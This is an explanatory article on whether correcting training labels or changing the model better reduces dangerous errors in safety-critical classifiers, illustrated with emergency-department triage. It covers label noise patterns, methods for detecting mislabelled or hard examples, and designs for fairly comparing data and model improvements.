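# Cleaning training data versus changing the model in safety-critical classifiers

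## What it means to change the data instead of the model

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into categories, such as emails into spam or not spam, or mammograms into suspicious or clear. Most classifiers learn from cases that somebody has already sorted. Developers who want fewer mistakes can take a model-centric approach, keeping the data fixed and changing the model's architecture (the kind of mathematical function it is), its loss (the penalty for errors during training) or its tuning. They can also take a data-centric approach, keeping the model and the training code fixed and changing the examples. The choice matters most in safety-critical uses, where a wrong answer can injure somebody.

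### How a classifier learns, and what there is to change

A hospital might want a computer to help with triage, the sorting of emergency patients by how soon they need care. Each past visit in its archive becomes a training example, with features (age, heart rate, blood pressure, main complaint) and a label, here "critical" or "can wait". The hospital has to decide where the labels come from. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) built triage models from the records of two American hospitals and based the labels on what happened later, counting death, or intensive care within 24 hours, as a bad outcome. The hospital could instead use the urgency level that the triage nurse chose on arrival, but those labels would include the nurse's mistakes.

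During training, the model turns each patient's features into a probability that the patient is critical, and the loss compares that probability with the label. A common loss is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the recorded label. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the total loss. Developers then test the model on patients they left out of training.

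The logarithm gives a few examples a large share of the loss. Suppose the model gives a man with a sprained ankle a 1% chance of being critical. If his label is "can wait", the loss is −ln 0.99, about 0.01. If a clerk ticked the wrong box and his label is "critical", the loss is −ln 0.01, about 4.6, which is as much as some 450 correctly labelled ankles. Training will push the model towards the clerk's mistake. But the loss is also 4.6 when a patient with unremarkable symptoms and a 1% estimate really was having a heart attack, even though that label is right and the model is wrong.

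To change the model, the hospital's developers could swap decision trees for a neural network, or weight a missed critical patient ten times as heavily in the loss. They could also use noise-robust training, which limits the effect of wrong labels through the loss or the training procedure, for instance by capping the loss from any one example. To change the data, they could correct the ankle patient's label, delete his record, or find more heart attack cases to train on. MIT's *Data-Centric AI vs. Model-Centric AI*, a set of course notes, recommends doing both, by first training a baseline model, then using it to improve the dataset, then trying other models on the improved data.

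### Deleting and correcting

"Cleaning the data" covers operations with quite different consequences. *Identifying Mislabeled Instances in Classification Datasets* (2019) lists the possible responses to wrong labels as robust algorithms, automatic removal, and re-evaluation by an expert. Using a robust algorithm changes the model, while the other two change the data. Removal, or filtering, discards the example, whereas re-evaluation leads to relabelling, which keeps the example and corrects its label.

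Filtering out the mislabelled ankle removes a misleading example but leaves the training set one record smaller. Relabelling it replaces the misleading example with a useful one, but somebody qualified has to look at the file, and experts make labelling mistakes too. Filtering out the heart attack removes a correct record. The training set looks cleaner, but the model loses one of the few examples from which it could have learned what such a patient looks like.

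Some developers deliberately remove hard training cases. In *Filtering instances and rejecting predictions to obtain reliable models in healthcare*, Valeriano, Kohan Marzagão and colleagues (2025) delete the hardest cases to make the model more confident about straightforward patients, but warn that this can discard rare cases with clinical value. Other developers remove hard cases by accident while searching for wrong labels, because they usually look for examples that are difficult for models. *Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) warns that relying on measures of difficulty alone can remove hard examples whose labels are correct.

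### Why an example is hard

A hard instance is an example that many different models would misclassify, whether or not its label is correct. Hard instances are common. In *An Instance Level Analysis of Data Complexity*, Smith, Martinez and Giraud-Carrier ran nine learning algorithms on more than 190,000 examples from 64 datasets. They found that 17.5% of the examples were misclassified by at least half of the algorithms, and 2.3% by all nine.

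Smith and colleagues found that the strongest influence was class overlap, where examples with nearly the same features belong to different classes, although a wrong label is the more obvious cause. One of their measures of overlap is the share of an example's nearest neighbours that have a different label. A mislabelled example also scores high on this measure, so some of what they counted as overlap may be label error.

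In triage, overlap might be two fifty-year-olds with chest pain and normal vital signs, one with heartburn and the other with a blocked artery. Both labels are right, so relabelling would not help. The underlying problem is often missing information, and here a new measurement would help more than any edit to the existing records. A blood test might distinguish the two patients, but *Development and internal validation of triage-stage prediction models for short-term critical outcomes* describes triage staff as working with limited information and under time pressure.

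Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, distinguish atypical examples, which are rare but valid members of the population, from outliers, which fall outside it. They treat outliers as candidates for filtering, but argue that atypical examples should not necessarily be removed and that developers may need to collect more of them. A patient whose heart attack causes only nausea and fatigue is atypical in this sense, whereas a dummy record that a software engineer left in a triage archive would be an outlier.

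### Patterns of label noise

Label noise means recorded labels that differ from the true ones, and the damage depends heavily on the pattern.

Under random noise, every patient's label flips with the same probability η, as when a clerk occasionally mistypes. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) traces this noise model to Dana Angluin and Philip Laird in 1988 and explains that it is comparatively benign because it preserves the expected ranking of classifiers. A classifier whose true error rate is R disagrees with the noisy labels at a rate of η + (1 − 2η)R. With η at 10%, a classifier that errs on 5% of patients disagrees with 14% of the labels, and one that errs on 20% disagrees with 26%. The better classifier has the lower disagreement rate as long as η is below one half.

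With class-dependent noise, the chance of a wrong label depends on the true class. For example, nurses who choose the more urgent label when in doubt will mark many well patients as urgent and few sick ones as able to wait. With instance-dependent noise, the chance also varies with the individual case. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) gives the example of a blurry X-ray, which is more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one.

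Real triage records seem to contain noise that depends on both class and patient. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) studied 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in Northern California. They compared the urgency level staff assigned, on the five-level scale most US departments use, with the care patients turned out to need. They estimated that staff overtriaged 28.9% of visits (rated them too urgent) and undertriaged 3.3%. After adjustment for other characteristics, the relative risk of undertriage was 30% higher for people taking insulin or a related class of diabetes drugs, and 18.5% higher for Black patients than for White patients.

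A model trained on those urgency levels could score better by copying the errors than by avoiding them, and more records of the same kind would not fix this. However, part of the mismatch is due to missing information rather than label noise in the strict sense, because the comparison assumes that staff could know when a patient arrives what care the patient will end up needing.

Many papers on label noise use the abbreviations NCAR, NAR and NNAR (noisy completely at random, at random, and not at random), but not always with the same meanings. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) classifies noise that depends on a case's features as NNAR, while Diochnos classifies it as NAR and reserves NNAR for noise that an adversary chooses. Seedat and colleagues found that developers of methods for spotting hard examples had mostly tested them on uniform random flips. *Benchmarking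 Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) describes instance-dependent noise as the better model of real annotation errors. A method that handles random flips may therefore not handle the systematic labeling errors of a triage desk.

### What makes a classifier safety-critical

In triage, a miss usually does more harm than a false alarm. Sax and colleagues note that undertriage delays treatment and contributes to illness and death. Overtriage mostly takes up beds and staff, although in a crowded department that can delay other patients' care. The dangerous cases are also rare. In the triage data that Brown and colleagues used, about 6% of patients had the bad outcome.

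People act on a classifier's predictions and on how confident it appears to be. Brown and colleagues were concerned with over-reliance, where a clinician accepts a prediction they should have rejected. They used a computer simulation of clinicians' decisions to test the effect of hiding predictions that a second model rated as unreliable. High-confidence errors are the worst kind here because they give the clinician no reason to check the prediction.

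### Reading the scores

This invented example shows what the usual measures capture. It groups 1,000 patients, 60 of them critical, by the model's predicted risk.

| Stated risk of being critical | Patients | Actually critical | Not critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| 40% | 50 | 20 | 30 |
| 1% | 900 | 10 | 890 |
| All | 1,000 | 60 | 940 |

Suppose the model flags every patient whose stated risk is above 50%, which means the top row. Its accuracy is 95%, but a model that flagged nobody would score 94%. Precision is the share of flagged patients who are critical, 30 of 50, or 60%. Recall (also called sensitivity) is the share of critical patients whom the model flags, 30 of 60, or 50%. The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.55 for the critical class and 0.97 for the "can wait" class. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 0.76, so the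 rare class counts as much as the common one.

Lowering the cut-off to 30% makes the model flag the 40% row too. It then misses 10 critical patients instead of 30, but it raises 30 more false alarms and its accuracy falls to 94%. Most doctors would probably prefer this cut-off, although anyone choosing by accuracy would reject it.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen critical patient has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen non-critical one, with ties counting half. It does not depend on a cut-off. The model ranks the equivalent of 50,450 of the 56,400 possible pairs here correctly, for an AUC of 0.89.

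Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is correct. Of the 50 patients the model gives a 40% chance of being critical, 20 are critical, which matches the prediction exactly. Of those it gives an 80% chance, only 60% are critical, so it is overconfident about the patients it flags. AUC does not measure this because it depends only on the order of the scores.

Abstention means that the classifier declines to decide and passes the case to a person, and coverage is the share of cases it does decide. Valeriano and colleagues define confidence as the probability of the more likely class, so it is 80%, 60% and 99% in the three rows. A hospital that requires at least 75% confidence would pass the cases in the middle row to a nurse. Coverage is then 95%, and recall on the decided cases rises from 50% to 75%, or 30 of 40, but the model finds the same 30 critical patients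 as before. The 5% of cases it passes on contain a third of all critical patients, and whether they are any safer depends on the nurse. Human triage is also imperfect. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Emergency Department Triage* reports agreement between raters at a kappa of 0.4 to 0.6, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Abstention changes neither the training data nor the model, so any gain from it should not be credited to either approach.

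A model can also have good overall results and still perform poorly on a subgroup of the population. *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, a study of children's triage, describes a model that made fewer of certain hazardous undertriage errors than its comparator but had a recall of only 38.2% for the sickest children.

### From noise filtering to "data-centric AI"

Researchers worked on bad training data long before that work got its current name. In the 1990s, Carla Brodley and Mark Friedl used classifiers to filter out examples that looked mislabelled. Most machine-learning contests, however, fixed the dataset and had people compete on the code.

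Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and entrepreneur, campaigned in 2021 to reverse this. *What About the Data?* (2024) credits him with coining the term "data-centric AI" that year for "the discipline of systematically engineering the data used to build an AI system". In *Ready, Set, Improve the Data!* (2021), Ng announced a contest in which entrants had to improve a noisy collection of handwritten Roman numerals. He argued that for many applications an open-source model already works well enough if developers can prepare the right data, and elsewhere he supported this with figures from factory inspection. A workshop on the subject at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, drew 100 papers that year, Ng reported in *The NeurIPS Data-Centric AI Workshop Was Amazing!*. *Data-centric AI* (Zha, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) attributes the term's popularity mainly to Ng's campaign and notes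 that many of the techniques the term covers are not new.

Sources disagree about how far to take this idea. The MIT notes assert that seasoned data scientists get more from fixing data than from tinkering with models. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (Whang, Roh and colleagues, 2021) is more cautious. It reports that repairing well-defined errors before training does not necessarily improve accuracy, and it cites a survey that rates robust training as more effective. But it also says that when labels are poor enough, accuracy levels off no matter how many examples developers add, and only relabelling can improve it further.

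These are mostly claims about average accuracy, but a hospital needs to know whether changing the training data or changing the model would prevent more of the errors that injure people, for the same effort and on the patients it will actually see, including unusual ones. It could easily turn out that correcting wrong labels prevents more of these errors than changing the model does, and that deleting hard cases prevents fewer.

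## How mislabelled and hard training examples are found

A hospital with 100,000 triage visits in its archive can't pay doctors to reread every file, so its developers must choose which records to check. Most methods for choosing them train a model on the archive, wrong labels included, and then flag the records to whose labels the model assigns a low probability. The methods differ in how many models they use, when during training they measure the probability, and what they compare it with.

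### Instance hardness

Instance hardness is one minus the average probability that a set of models gives to an example's recorded label. With m models,

IH = 1 − (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ) / m

where pⱼ is the probability that model j gives to the recorded label. Paiva, Valeriano and colleagues (2021), in *PyHard*, present a software tool that computes this from seven models: logistic regression, a neural network, two support vector machines, a random forest, bagging and gradient boosting. Suppose a patient's recorded label is "critical", and the seven models give that label probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. These add up to 1.2, the average is 0.17, and the hardness is 0.83. Paiva and colleagues treat records below 0.4 as easy.

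The probabilities have to come from versions of the models that did not train on the record being scored. A random forest can memorise its training set, and would then give a high probability even to a clerk's mistakes. Cross-validation avoids this. The developers split the archive into five parts, train on four of them, predict the labels in the fifth, and repeat until they have predicted the labels in every part. Paiva and colleagues also tune each model's settings within the four training parts, which makes it less likely that a record looks hard only because a model has poor settings.

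Valeriano and colleagues prefer several models to one because removing records based on a single model's results may introduce that model's bias. A record can be hard for a model that draws straight boundaries between classes and easy for one that draws curved boundaries. But the seven models' results are not fully independent, because random forests, bagging and gradient boosting usually all consist of decision trees, and all seven models use the same columns of data. If the archive has no blood tests, all seven will probably misclassify the same heart attacks.

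### Confident learning

Instance hardness ranks the records but does not estimate how many are mislabelled. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes a method that also estimates this number, separately for each pair of classes. It works with any model that outputs probabilities.

The method starts with out-of-sample probabilities from cross-validation. In an invented archive of 12 patients, four have the label "critical", and the model gives them a 70%, 60%, 28% and 2% chance of being critical. The other eight have the label "can wait". The model gives one of these a 45% chance of being critical, another 17%, and the remaining six 3% each.

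The next step is to set a threshold for each class, equal to the average probability of that class among the records with that label. For "critical" this is the average of 70%, 60%, 28% and 2%, or 40%. For "can wait" it is 90%. A record counts as a likely member of a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches more than one threshold, it counts as a likely member of the class with the higher probability.

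| Recorded label | Likely critical | Likely can wait | Reaches neither threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Can wait | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The method scales up each row to cover the records that reached neither threshold. This gives an estimated 1.3 wrong labels among the "critical" records and 1.1 among the "can wait" records, together about 21% of the archive.

In the last step, pruning, Northcutt and colleagues by default delete the records in the two cells where the recorded and estimated labels differ. A variant called prune by class uses the table only to estimate how many records are mislabelled in each class. It then deletes that many from the class, starting with those whose recorded label has the lowest probability. In this example, both rules delete the records of the "critical" patient at 2% and the "can wait" patient at 45%.

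The separate thresholds help when one class is rare, because models seldom give a rare class a high probability. A simpler rule would flag every record whose label differs from the model's top prediction. Here it would flag two of the four "critical" records and none of the others.

Northcutt and colleagues prove that their method finds exactly the wrong labels under certain conditions:

- The chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class.
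- For every label, true members of the class are more likely to receive it than members of any other class.
- No record reaches two thresholds at once.
- The model's probabilities can be inaccurate, but not by enough to put a record on the wrong side of a threshold.

Triage data probably break the first condition, since Sax and colleagues found that undertriage was more likely for some groups of patients than for others. The last condition is more of a problem, because if the patient at 2% was having a heart attack, the model has put a correctly labelled record on the wrong side of both thresholds and the guarantee no longer applies. In effect, the guarantee covers archives in which the model scores no correctly labelled patient like a member of the other class. Deleting that patient's record would remove a quarter of the records labelled "critical".

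### Scores from the course of training

Neural networks train in epochs, or full passes through the data. They tend to learn the general pattern first and memorise exceptions later, which Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025) call early learning in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*. A network's predictions may differ from a wrong label for most of training but match it by the end, so several methods keep a record of every epoch.

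Area under the margin (AUM) uses logits, the raw scores that a network computes for each class before converting them into probabilities. At each epoch, the margin is the logit of the recorded label minus the highest logit among the other classes. AUM is the average margin over all epochs, and a record with a low AUM is suspect. For example, if an ankle patient's mislabelled record has margins of −3, −2, −1 and +2 over four epochs, the positive final margin would not raise suspicion by itself, but the AUM is −1.

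Data-IQ, as described by Seedat and colleagues, sorts training records using the probability pₜ that the model gives the recorded label at epoch t. It computes two averages over training, the confidence, which is the mean of pₜ, and the uncertainty, which is the mean of pₜ(1 − pₜ). Records with high confidence and low uncertainty are easy, those with low confidence and low uncertainty are hard, and those with high uncertainty are ambiguous. A record whose pₜ stays at 0.9 and one whose pₜ stays at 0.1 both have an uncertainty of 0.09, but the first is easy and the second is hard. A record whose pₜ stays at 0.5 has the maximum uncertainty, 0.25, and is ambiguous. A related method, Data Maps, instead measures how much pₜ varies across epochs, which is zero for that last record.

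The ambiguous group is useful in triage because it would probably contain cases whose labels are not worth rechecking, such as heartburn and a blocked artery with the same symptoms. The mislabelled ankle case would end up in the hard group, but so would a correctly labelled heart attack with unremarkable symptoms.

### Influence values

An influence value estimates how much one training record changes a model's predictions. The influence of record A on patient B is the probability that the model classifies B correctly when A is in the training set, minus that probability when A is left out. Developers can estimate it by training the same algorithm many times on random subsets of the archive.

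A record can also influence its own prediction. Suppose models trained with the ankle record reproduce its label 90% of the time, and models trained without it do so 10%. The influence is then 0.8, which suggests that the model can only get this label by memorising it. Valeriano and colleagues turned influence values into a hardness score between 0 and 1 and used it as a single-algorithm baseline to compare with instance hardness.

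The result depends heavily on the algorithm. A deep decision tree can grow a separate branch for one odd record, so that record's influence on itself is large. Logistic regression has a single weight for each feature and can hardly adjust to one patient in 100,000, so the same record's influence on itself would be near zero. The retraining also takes a lot of computation. Seedat and colleagues excluded a related technique, Data Shapley, from their comparison, citing evidence that it is computationally infeasible for image datasets of more than 1,000 examples.

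### How many wrong labels the detectors find

Pickler and colleagues compared 25 variants of these detectors, excluding influence values, in 17 settings, each a dataset with a known set of wrong labels. Every detector had to flag exactly as many examples as there were wrong labels, and the researchers measured the share of wrong labels it missed. Each missed error therefore meant that a correctly labelled example was flagged instead, so a miss rate of 30% also means that 30% of the flags are false alarms.

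The best all-round detector was a new combination of two steps. It averages each class's predicted probability over all epochs, then divides the highest average among classes other than the recorded label by the recorded label's average and takes the logarithm. The table compares its miss rate with that of the prune-by-class variant of confident learning, run with cross-validation.

| Dataset and type of error | Labels wrong | Missed: average probability with margin | Missed: confident learning |
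|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, random flips | 20% | 7.2% | 9.3% |
| Small photographs, flips to one particular class | 20% | 6.1% | 33.1% |
| Small photographs, real errors | 9% | 23.4% | 37.4% |
| Small photographs, real errors | 40% | 12.6% | 16.5% |
| Clothing, real errors | 38% | 28.4% | 38.4% |
| Food, real errors | 19% | 35.1% | 44.7% |
| Credit card fraud, random flips | 20% | 11.5% | 35.9% |
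| Fetal heart recordings, random flips | 20% | 30.6% | 40.7% |

Confident learning normally determines how many examples to flag, so fixing that number could put it at a disadvantage. Pickler and colleagues checked this by using the number confident learning produced for both methods. On the food photographs, confident learning then missed 33.6% of the errors and the new detector missed 23.9%.

Real errors were mostly harder to find than random flips, which is discouraging for triage. Results were also poor on the fetal heart data, the only medical dataset among the 17 settings, even though its errors were random. Of its 1,700 training records, 340 had a wrong label. The new detector missed about 104 of these, or 31%, and flagged about 104 correct records. Seven other variants did better on this dataset. The best of them, which clusters records by their margins during training, missed 20.9%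 of the wrong labels, but its results were erratic in other settings. The researchers had also set it up using the true noise rate, which a hospital would not know.

For a classifier with only two classes, the margin adds nothing to the new detector. The other class's average probability is one minus that of the recorded label, so the margin doesn't change the ranking. Miss rates were identical with and without it on the two datasets with two classes, credit card fraud and mushrooms. A hospital sorting patients into "critical" and "can wait" would therefore gain only from averaging probabilities over training. On the fraud data, this averaging missed 11.5% of the errors, against 13.6% for the final epoch alone.

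In the benchmark, cross-validation usually worsened the results of detectors other than confident learning. Pickler and colleagues suggest this is because each model trains on less data and because models from different folds may not be equally confident, which distorts a ranking that pools their scores, but they did not test either explanation. Cross-validation did help single-epoch scores when the network had memorised many wrong labels. On a dataset of human activities, it cut the miss rate of the final-epoch margin from 31.8% to 25.7%, but averaging the margin over training without cross-validation cut it to 7.7%. Averaging over training isn't possible for models that don't train in stages, such as random forests, so instance hardness still needs cross-validation.

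All of these detectors assume that most labels in a class are right. In the clothing data, one class had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most detectors did no better than chance on it. The same problem would arise if triage staff underrated the urgency of most patients of one kind.

Northcutt and colleagues found similar rates of false alarms in their own tests. On small photographs with 20% of the labels wrong in a class-dependent pattern, their default method found 86% to 88% of the errors, and 67% to 70% of the labels it flagged were wrong. They also ran a variant on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where people who checked 500 randomly chosen flagged images found a problem with only 58%. Some of those 58% showed several objects or belonged to overlapping categories, so the share with a plainly wrong label was lower.

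### Why rare correct cases get flagged too

All these scores measure disagreement between a label and a model, and it can be the model that is wrong. When Northcutt and colleagues applied confident learning to Amazon product reviews, most of the flags looked reasonable to them, but the method also flagged sarcastic reviews. One star is the right label for a review whose praise is sarcastic. The classifier represented each review as an average of its words, so it could not represent sarcasm.

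Paiva and colleagues found the same mixture of mislabelled and atypical records in hospital data. They computed instance hardness for 5,156 people with COVID-19 in São José dos Campos, Brazil, half of whom later needed hospital care. The models predicted this from age, sex, symptoms and existing illnesses. One cluster of very hard records carried the label "not hospitalised". The researchers checked the original records and found that some of these people had the wrong label, while others were atypical cases, such as people who had sought hospital care too late. Another hard cluster contained people who were hospitalised with few and mild symptoms, possibly because symptoms were left off the form. These labels may be right and the features wrong, so neither relabelling nor deleting the records is the obvious remedy.

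The largest comparison of hardness scores does not resolve this. Seedat and colleagues tested 13 scores, including AUM, Data-IQ and confident learning, on eight types of hardness. They started from two image datasets with almost no wrong labels and made a known share of the examples hard. For some types they changed labels, at random or in patterns. For others they blurred the images, replaced them with unrelated ones, or shifted and magnified them to make them atypical. The share was 5% to 25% for atypical and unrelated images and 10% to 50% for the other types. They then trained two kinds of neural network and measured how well each score ranked the altered examples above the rest, in more than 14,000 setups. They repeated the tests on two tabular datasets and on chest X-rays that several radiologists had checked.

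In a comparison of detection methods led by Seedat, random wrong labels and unrelated images were much easier to detect than atypical images or wrong labels that depended on the individual case. Every method got worse as the share of hard examples approached one half. AUM, Data-IQ and Data Maps did best overall. Seedat also led the work on Data-IQ, but the differences between methods of the same family were not statistically significant, so there is little reason to suspect favouritism.

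Seedat and colleagues recommend these scores for general use because they respond to many types of hardness, but this is a drawback for filtering. The main tests introduced one type at a time, so a score did well if it picked out wrong labels in one run and atypical images in another. In a real archive that contains both, such a score would put wrong labels and atypical images together at the top of the list. The researchers acknowledge that the scores cannot show which type of hardness a dataset contains. One experiment combined altered images with wrong labels, but it measured whether the scores found the hard examples, not whether they could separate the two causes.

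How much this matters depends on the ratio of wrong labels to rare cases. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 visits, 600 are truly critical, and the model gives 60 of them a low probability of being critical. If a clerk gets 1% of labels wrong at random, about 94 patients who could wait are labelled "critical". A detector that flags every "critical" record with a low probability would flag these 94 along with about 59 correctly labelled atypical patients, so 39% of its flags would be false alarms. If the clerk gets only 0.1% wrong, there are about 9 errors and still about 60 atypical patients, so 86% of the flags are false alarms. Deleting the flagged records removes nearly all the atypical critical patients from the training set in both cases, but in the second case it removes only about 9 errors.

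Pickler and colleagues' results for small photographs, which had two sets of real labels, show the same tendency. False alarms made up 12.6% of their best detector's flags when 40% of the labels were wrong and 23.4% when 9% were wrong, although the kinds of error may also have differed between the two sets.

### Telling the two apart

Unusual features are one clue that a record is atypical rather than mislabelled, because mislabelling changes only the label. A sprained ankle mislabelled "critical" closely resembles hundreds of others labelled "can wait". A heart attack that causes only nausea and fatigue may resemble few other records, whatever their label.

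One of the 13 scores, prototypicality, measures how far an example lies from the centre of its labelled class in the network's internal representation of the data. Seedat and colleagues found it very good at detecting wrong labels that depend on the individual case, but they also recommend it for finding inputs that have shifted. A large distance therefore doesn't prove that the label is wrong. Developers would also need to check whether the example lies close to the centre of another class, which would point to a wrong label, or far from all of them, which would point to a rare case or an outlier.

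This check fails for a heart attack patient whose recorded features are all ordinary. That patient looks the same in the data as a healthy person mislabelled as a heart attack patient, so no score computed from the same columns can separate them.

In principle, another clue is how training on a case changes the model's accuracy on similar patients. A wrong label should lower it, while a rare but correctly labelled case should raise it. Testing this requires other patients of the same rare kind with trustworthy labels, and an archive may have very few.

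The table comparing recorded labels with likely true labels can also expose errors caused by the labelling rules. In ImageNet, the largest disagreement Northcutt and colleagues found was 645 images labelled "projectile" that probably belonged under "missile", a narrower category. But the table also included 437 images labelled as green lizards that looked like chameleons, and 435 labelled as chameleons that looked like green lizards. The labelling could have been careless, or the two animals may just be hard to tell apart in a photograph.

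Neither Seedat and colleagues nor Pickler and colleagues measured how often any of these clues correctly separates a wrong label from a rare case, so a hospital has no error rate to rely on. The surest approach is to check information the model did not have, as Paiva and colleagues did when they returned to the original records. For a triage archive, this could be a later blood test or the diagnosis at discharge. The detector is then used only to choose which files a doctor reads first. If it flags a correct record, the doctor loses a few minutes, whereas automatic filtering would remove that record from the training set.

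## How a gain from data is compared with a gain from a model

Suppose the hospital's doctors reread the flagged files and correct the labels, and a model trained on the corrected archive misses fewer critical patients than the old one. The hospital still doesn't know whether correcting labels was the best use of its money, because engineers might have prevented just as many misses by tuning the model.

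### A two-by-two design

To compare the gain from cleaning data with the gain from tuning the model, a hospital needs four models, one for each combination of raw or cleaned data with a default or tuned model. It tests all four on the same patients, and no one cleaning the data or tuning the model may use those patients' data.

In this invented example, 600 of the 10,000 patients in the test set are critical. Each of the four models flags the 1,000 patients with the highest predicted risk, so all create the same amount of work for the staff. The table shows how many critical patients each model misses.

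| | Default model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 180 | 150 |
| Cleaned data | 140 | 130 |

Cleaning prevents 40 misses with the default model and 20 with the tuned one, so its main effect is the average, 30. Tuning prevents 30 misses on raw data and 10 on cleaned data, so its main effect is 20. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of cleaning, 20 − 40 = −20 (some textbooks halve it). Doing both prevents 50 misses, but would prevent 40 + 30 = 70 if there were no interaction.

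An overlap like this is plausible if the tuning includes noise-robust training, which helps less once the labels are correct. The interaction can also be positive. If the model with both improvements missed only 90 patients, cleaning would prevent 60 misses with the tuned model and 40 with the default one. This could happen if the tuned model is larger and had been memorising the wrong labels.

When the gains overlap, the credit each method gets depends on which is applied first. A team that tunes first and then cleans goes from 180 misses to 150, then to 130, and would report that tuning prevented 30 misses and cleaning 20. A team that cleans first goes from 180 to 140, then to 130, and would report 40 for cleaning and 10 for tuning. Both teams end up with the same model but disagree about which method works better. Raschka (2024), in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, recommends alternating between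 data and model in real projects, but warns that changing both at once makes it hard to tell which change caused an improvement. Alternating is a sensible way to build a model, but it doesn't produce all four results.

The main effects are averages, but a particular hospital may care more about one cell. If its engineers have already spent a year on tuning, it should expect cleaning to prevent 20 misses, not 30.

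The hospital also has to decide in advance what counts as data. Augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples such as rotated images, is data-centric by Raschka's definition. But if developers write the rotation into the training code, it could also count as a change to the model. Switching augmentation from one category to the other could reverse the result of the comparison.

### Equal budgets, repeated runs and random deletion

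The table leaves out costs. If doctors spent 400 hours on the files and an engineer spent one afternoon on tuning, the 40 misses prevented by cleaning and the 30 prevented by tuning are not comparable. Cleaning and tuning should get the same labour budget, probably set in money, since doctors' and engineers' hours cost different amounts.

The engineers should also get as much computing as the data cleaning uses. Computing instance hardness with seven models and five-fold cross-validation takes at least 35 training runs before doctors review any files, so the engineers should get at least 35 runs for tuning. The model that combines both improvements needs its own tuning, because settings that suit noisy labels may be wrong for clean ones. It also uses both budgets, so a hospital that can afford only one has to choose between one improvement that leaves 140 misses and another that leaves 150.

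Neural networks start from random weights and usually process the examples in random order, so two runs of the same code on the same data can miss different patients. Developers should train each of the four models several times and report the spread of the results. The CleanML benchmark of data-cleaning methods applies a statistical procedure to repeated runs of this kind.

Repeated training does not make up for a small test set. Suppose the tuned model, on cleaned data, finds 35 critical patients whom the default model missed, but misses 25 whom the default model found. The net gain is 10 patients, with a standard error of about √(35 + 25), or 7.7, so it could easily be chance. If cleaning adds 60 patients to those found and removes 20, the net gain is 40, with a standard error of about 9, which is very unlikely to be chance.

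Filtering needs a further control because it changes the number of examples as well as their quality. If a filter deletes 2,000 records, developers should also train a model after deleting 2,000 records at random from the original archive. Random deletion usually makes a model slightly worse, but it can help because, with a fixed number of passes through the data, fewer records mean fewer adjustments to the model and less opportunity to memorise wrong labels. If random deletion prevents as many misses as the filter does, the filter's choice of records did not contribute to the gain.

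The random deletion should remove as many records from each class as the filter did. A filter that deletes mostly "can wait" records makes critical patients more common in the training set, and this alone raises the predicted risks. For relabelling, the equivalent control is to have doctors reread the same number of files, chosen at random. The comparison shows how much the detector added to the benefit of rereading files.

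### Errors in the test labels

Even when the test set is kept separate, its labels usually come from the same archive as the training labels and contain the same kinds of errors. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. Two of the three worked at Cleanlab, a company that makes software for finding label errors. The researchers used confident learning to flag suspect examples, then showed each one to five paid online workers, except in the two largest collections, where they checked only a sample. They counted a label as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

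The workers confirmed about half of the flags. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for a collection of quick sketches, and was 5.8% for ImageNet. These are lower bounds because the workers saw only flagged examples. When experts reviewed a sample of unflagged ImageNet images, they found a problem with 16%, which would bring the total to about 20%. But most of these images showed several objects or fitted neither of the labels offered. The experts agreed on a clear replacement label for only 3.2%.

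Correcting the test labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 ImageNet models, but the ranking changed greatly when Northcutt and colleagues scored the models only on the images with corrected labels. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a small network, rose from last to first. One explanation they offer is that larger networks are better at learning the labellers' systematic mistakes, which are scored as correct under the original test labels.

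Whether this changes the choice of model depends on how common the errors are. Suppose a large model is ahead of a small one by a points on correctly labelled cases, and behind by b points, scored on the corrected labels, on cases that were mislabelled. The two models tie when the share of mislabelled cases is

N = a / (a + b)

If the large model leads by 2 points on correctly labeled examples but trails by 20 on mislabeled ones when scored against corrected labels, the small model is the better choice once more than 9% of the labels are wrong. A developer who uses the original labels would not notice, because the large model can be ahead on both groups by those labels.

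Northcutt and colleagues estimated such tipping points by randomly removing correctly labelled images from the test set. Correctable errors initially made up 2.9% of the ImageNet images. When their share reached about 9%, ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a rise of about 5 percentage points let a smaller network overtake a larger one of the same design.

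A hospital shouldn't adopt 9% as a general threshold. The researchers used a ResNet-50 to flag the ImageNet errors and suggest new labels, so the corrected images may favour similar networks. ResNet-50 itself rose from 20th place to second. They also changed only the test set, whereas a hospital with many wrong test labels would probably have trained its models on many wrong labels too.

Test-label errors can also bias a comparison between data work and model work by understating the benefit of correcting the training labels. If the test labels are the triage nurses' uncorrected urgency levels, a model trained on the raw archive is marked correct when it repeats the nurses' mistakes, and a model trained on corrected labels is marked wrong when it avoids them.

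### Cleaning the test set along with the training set

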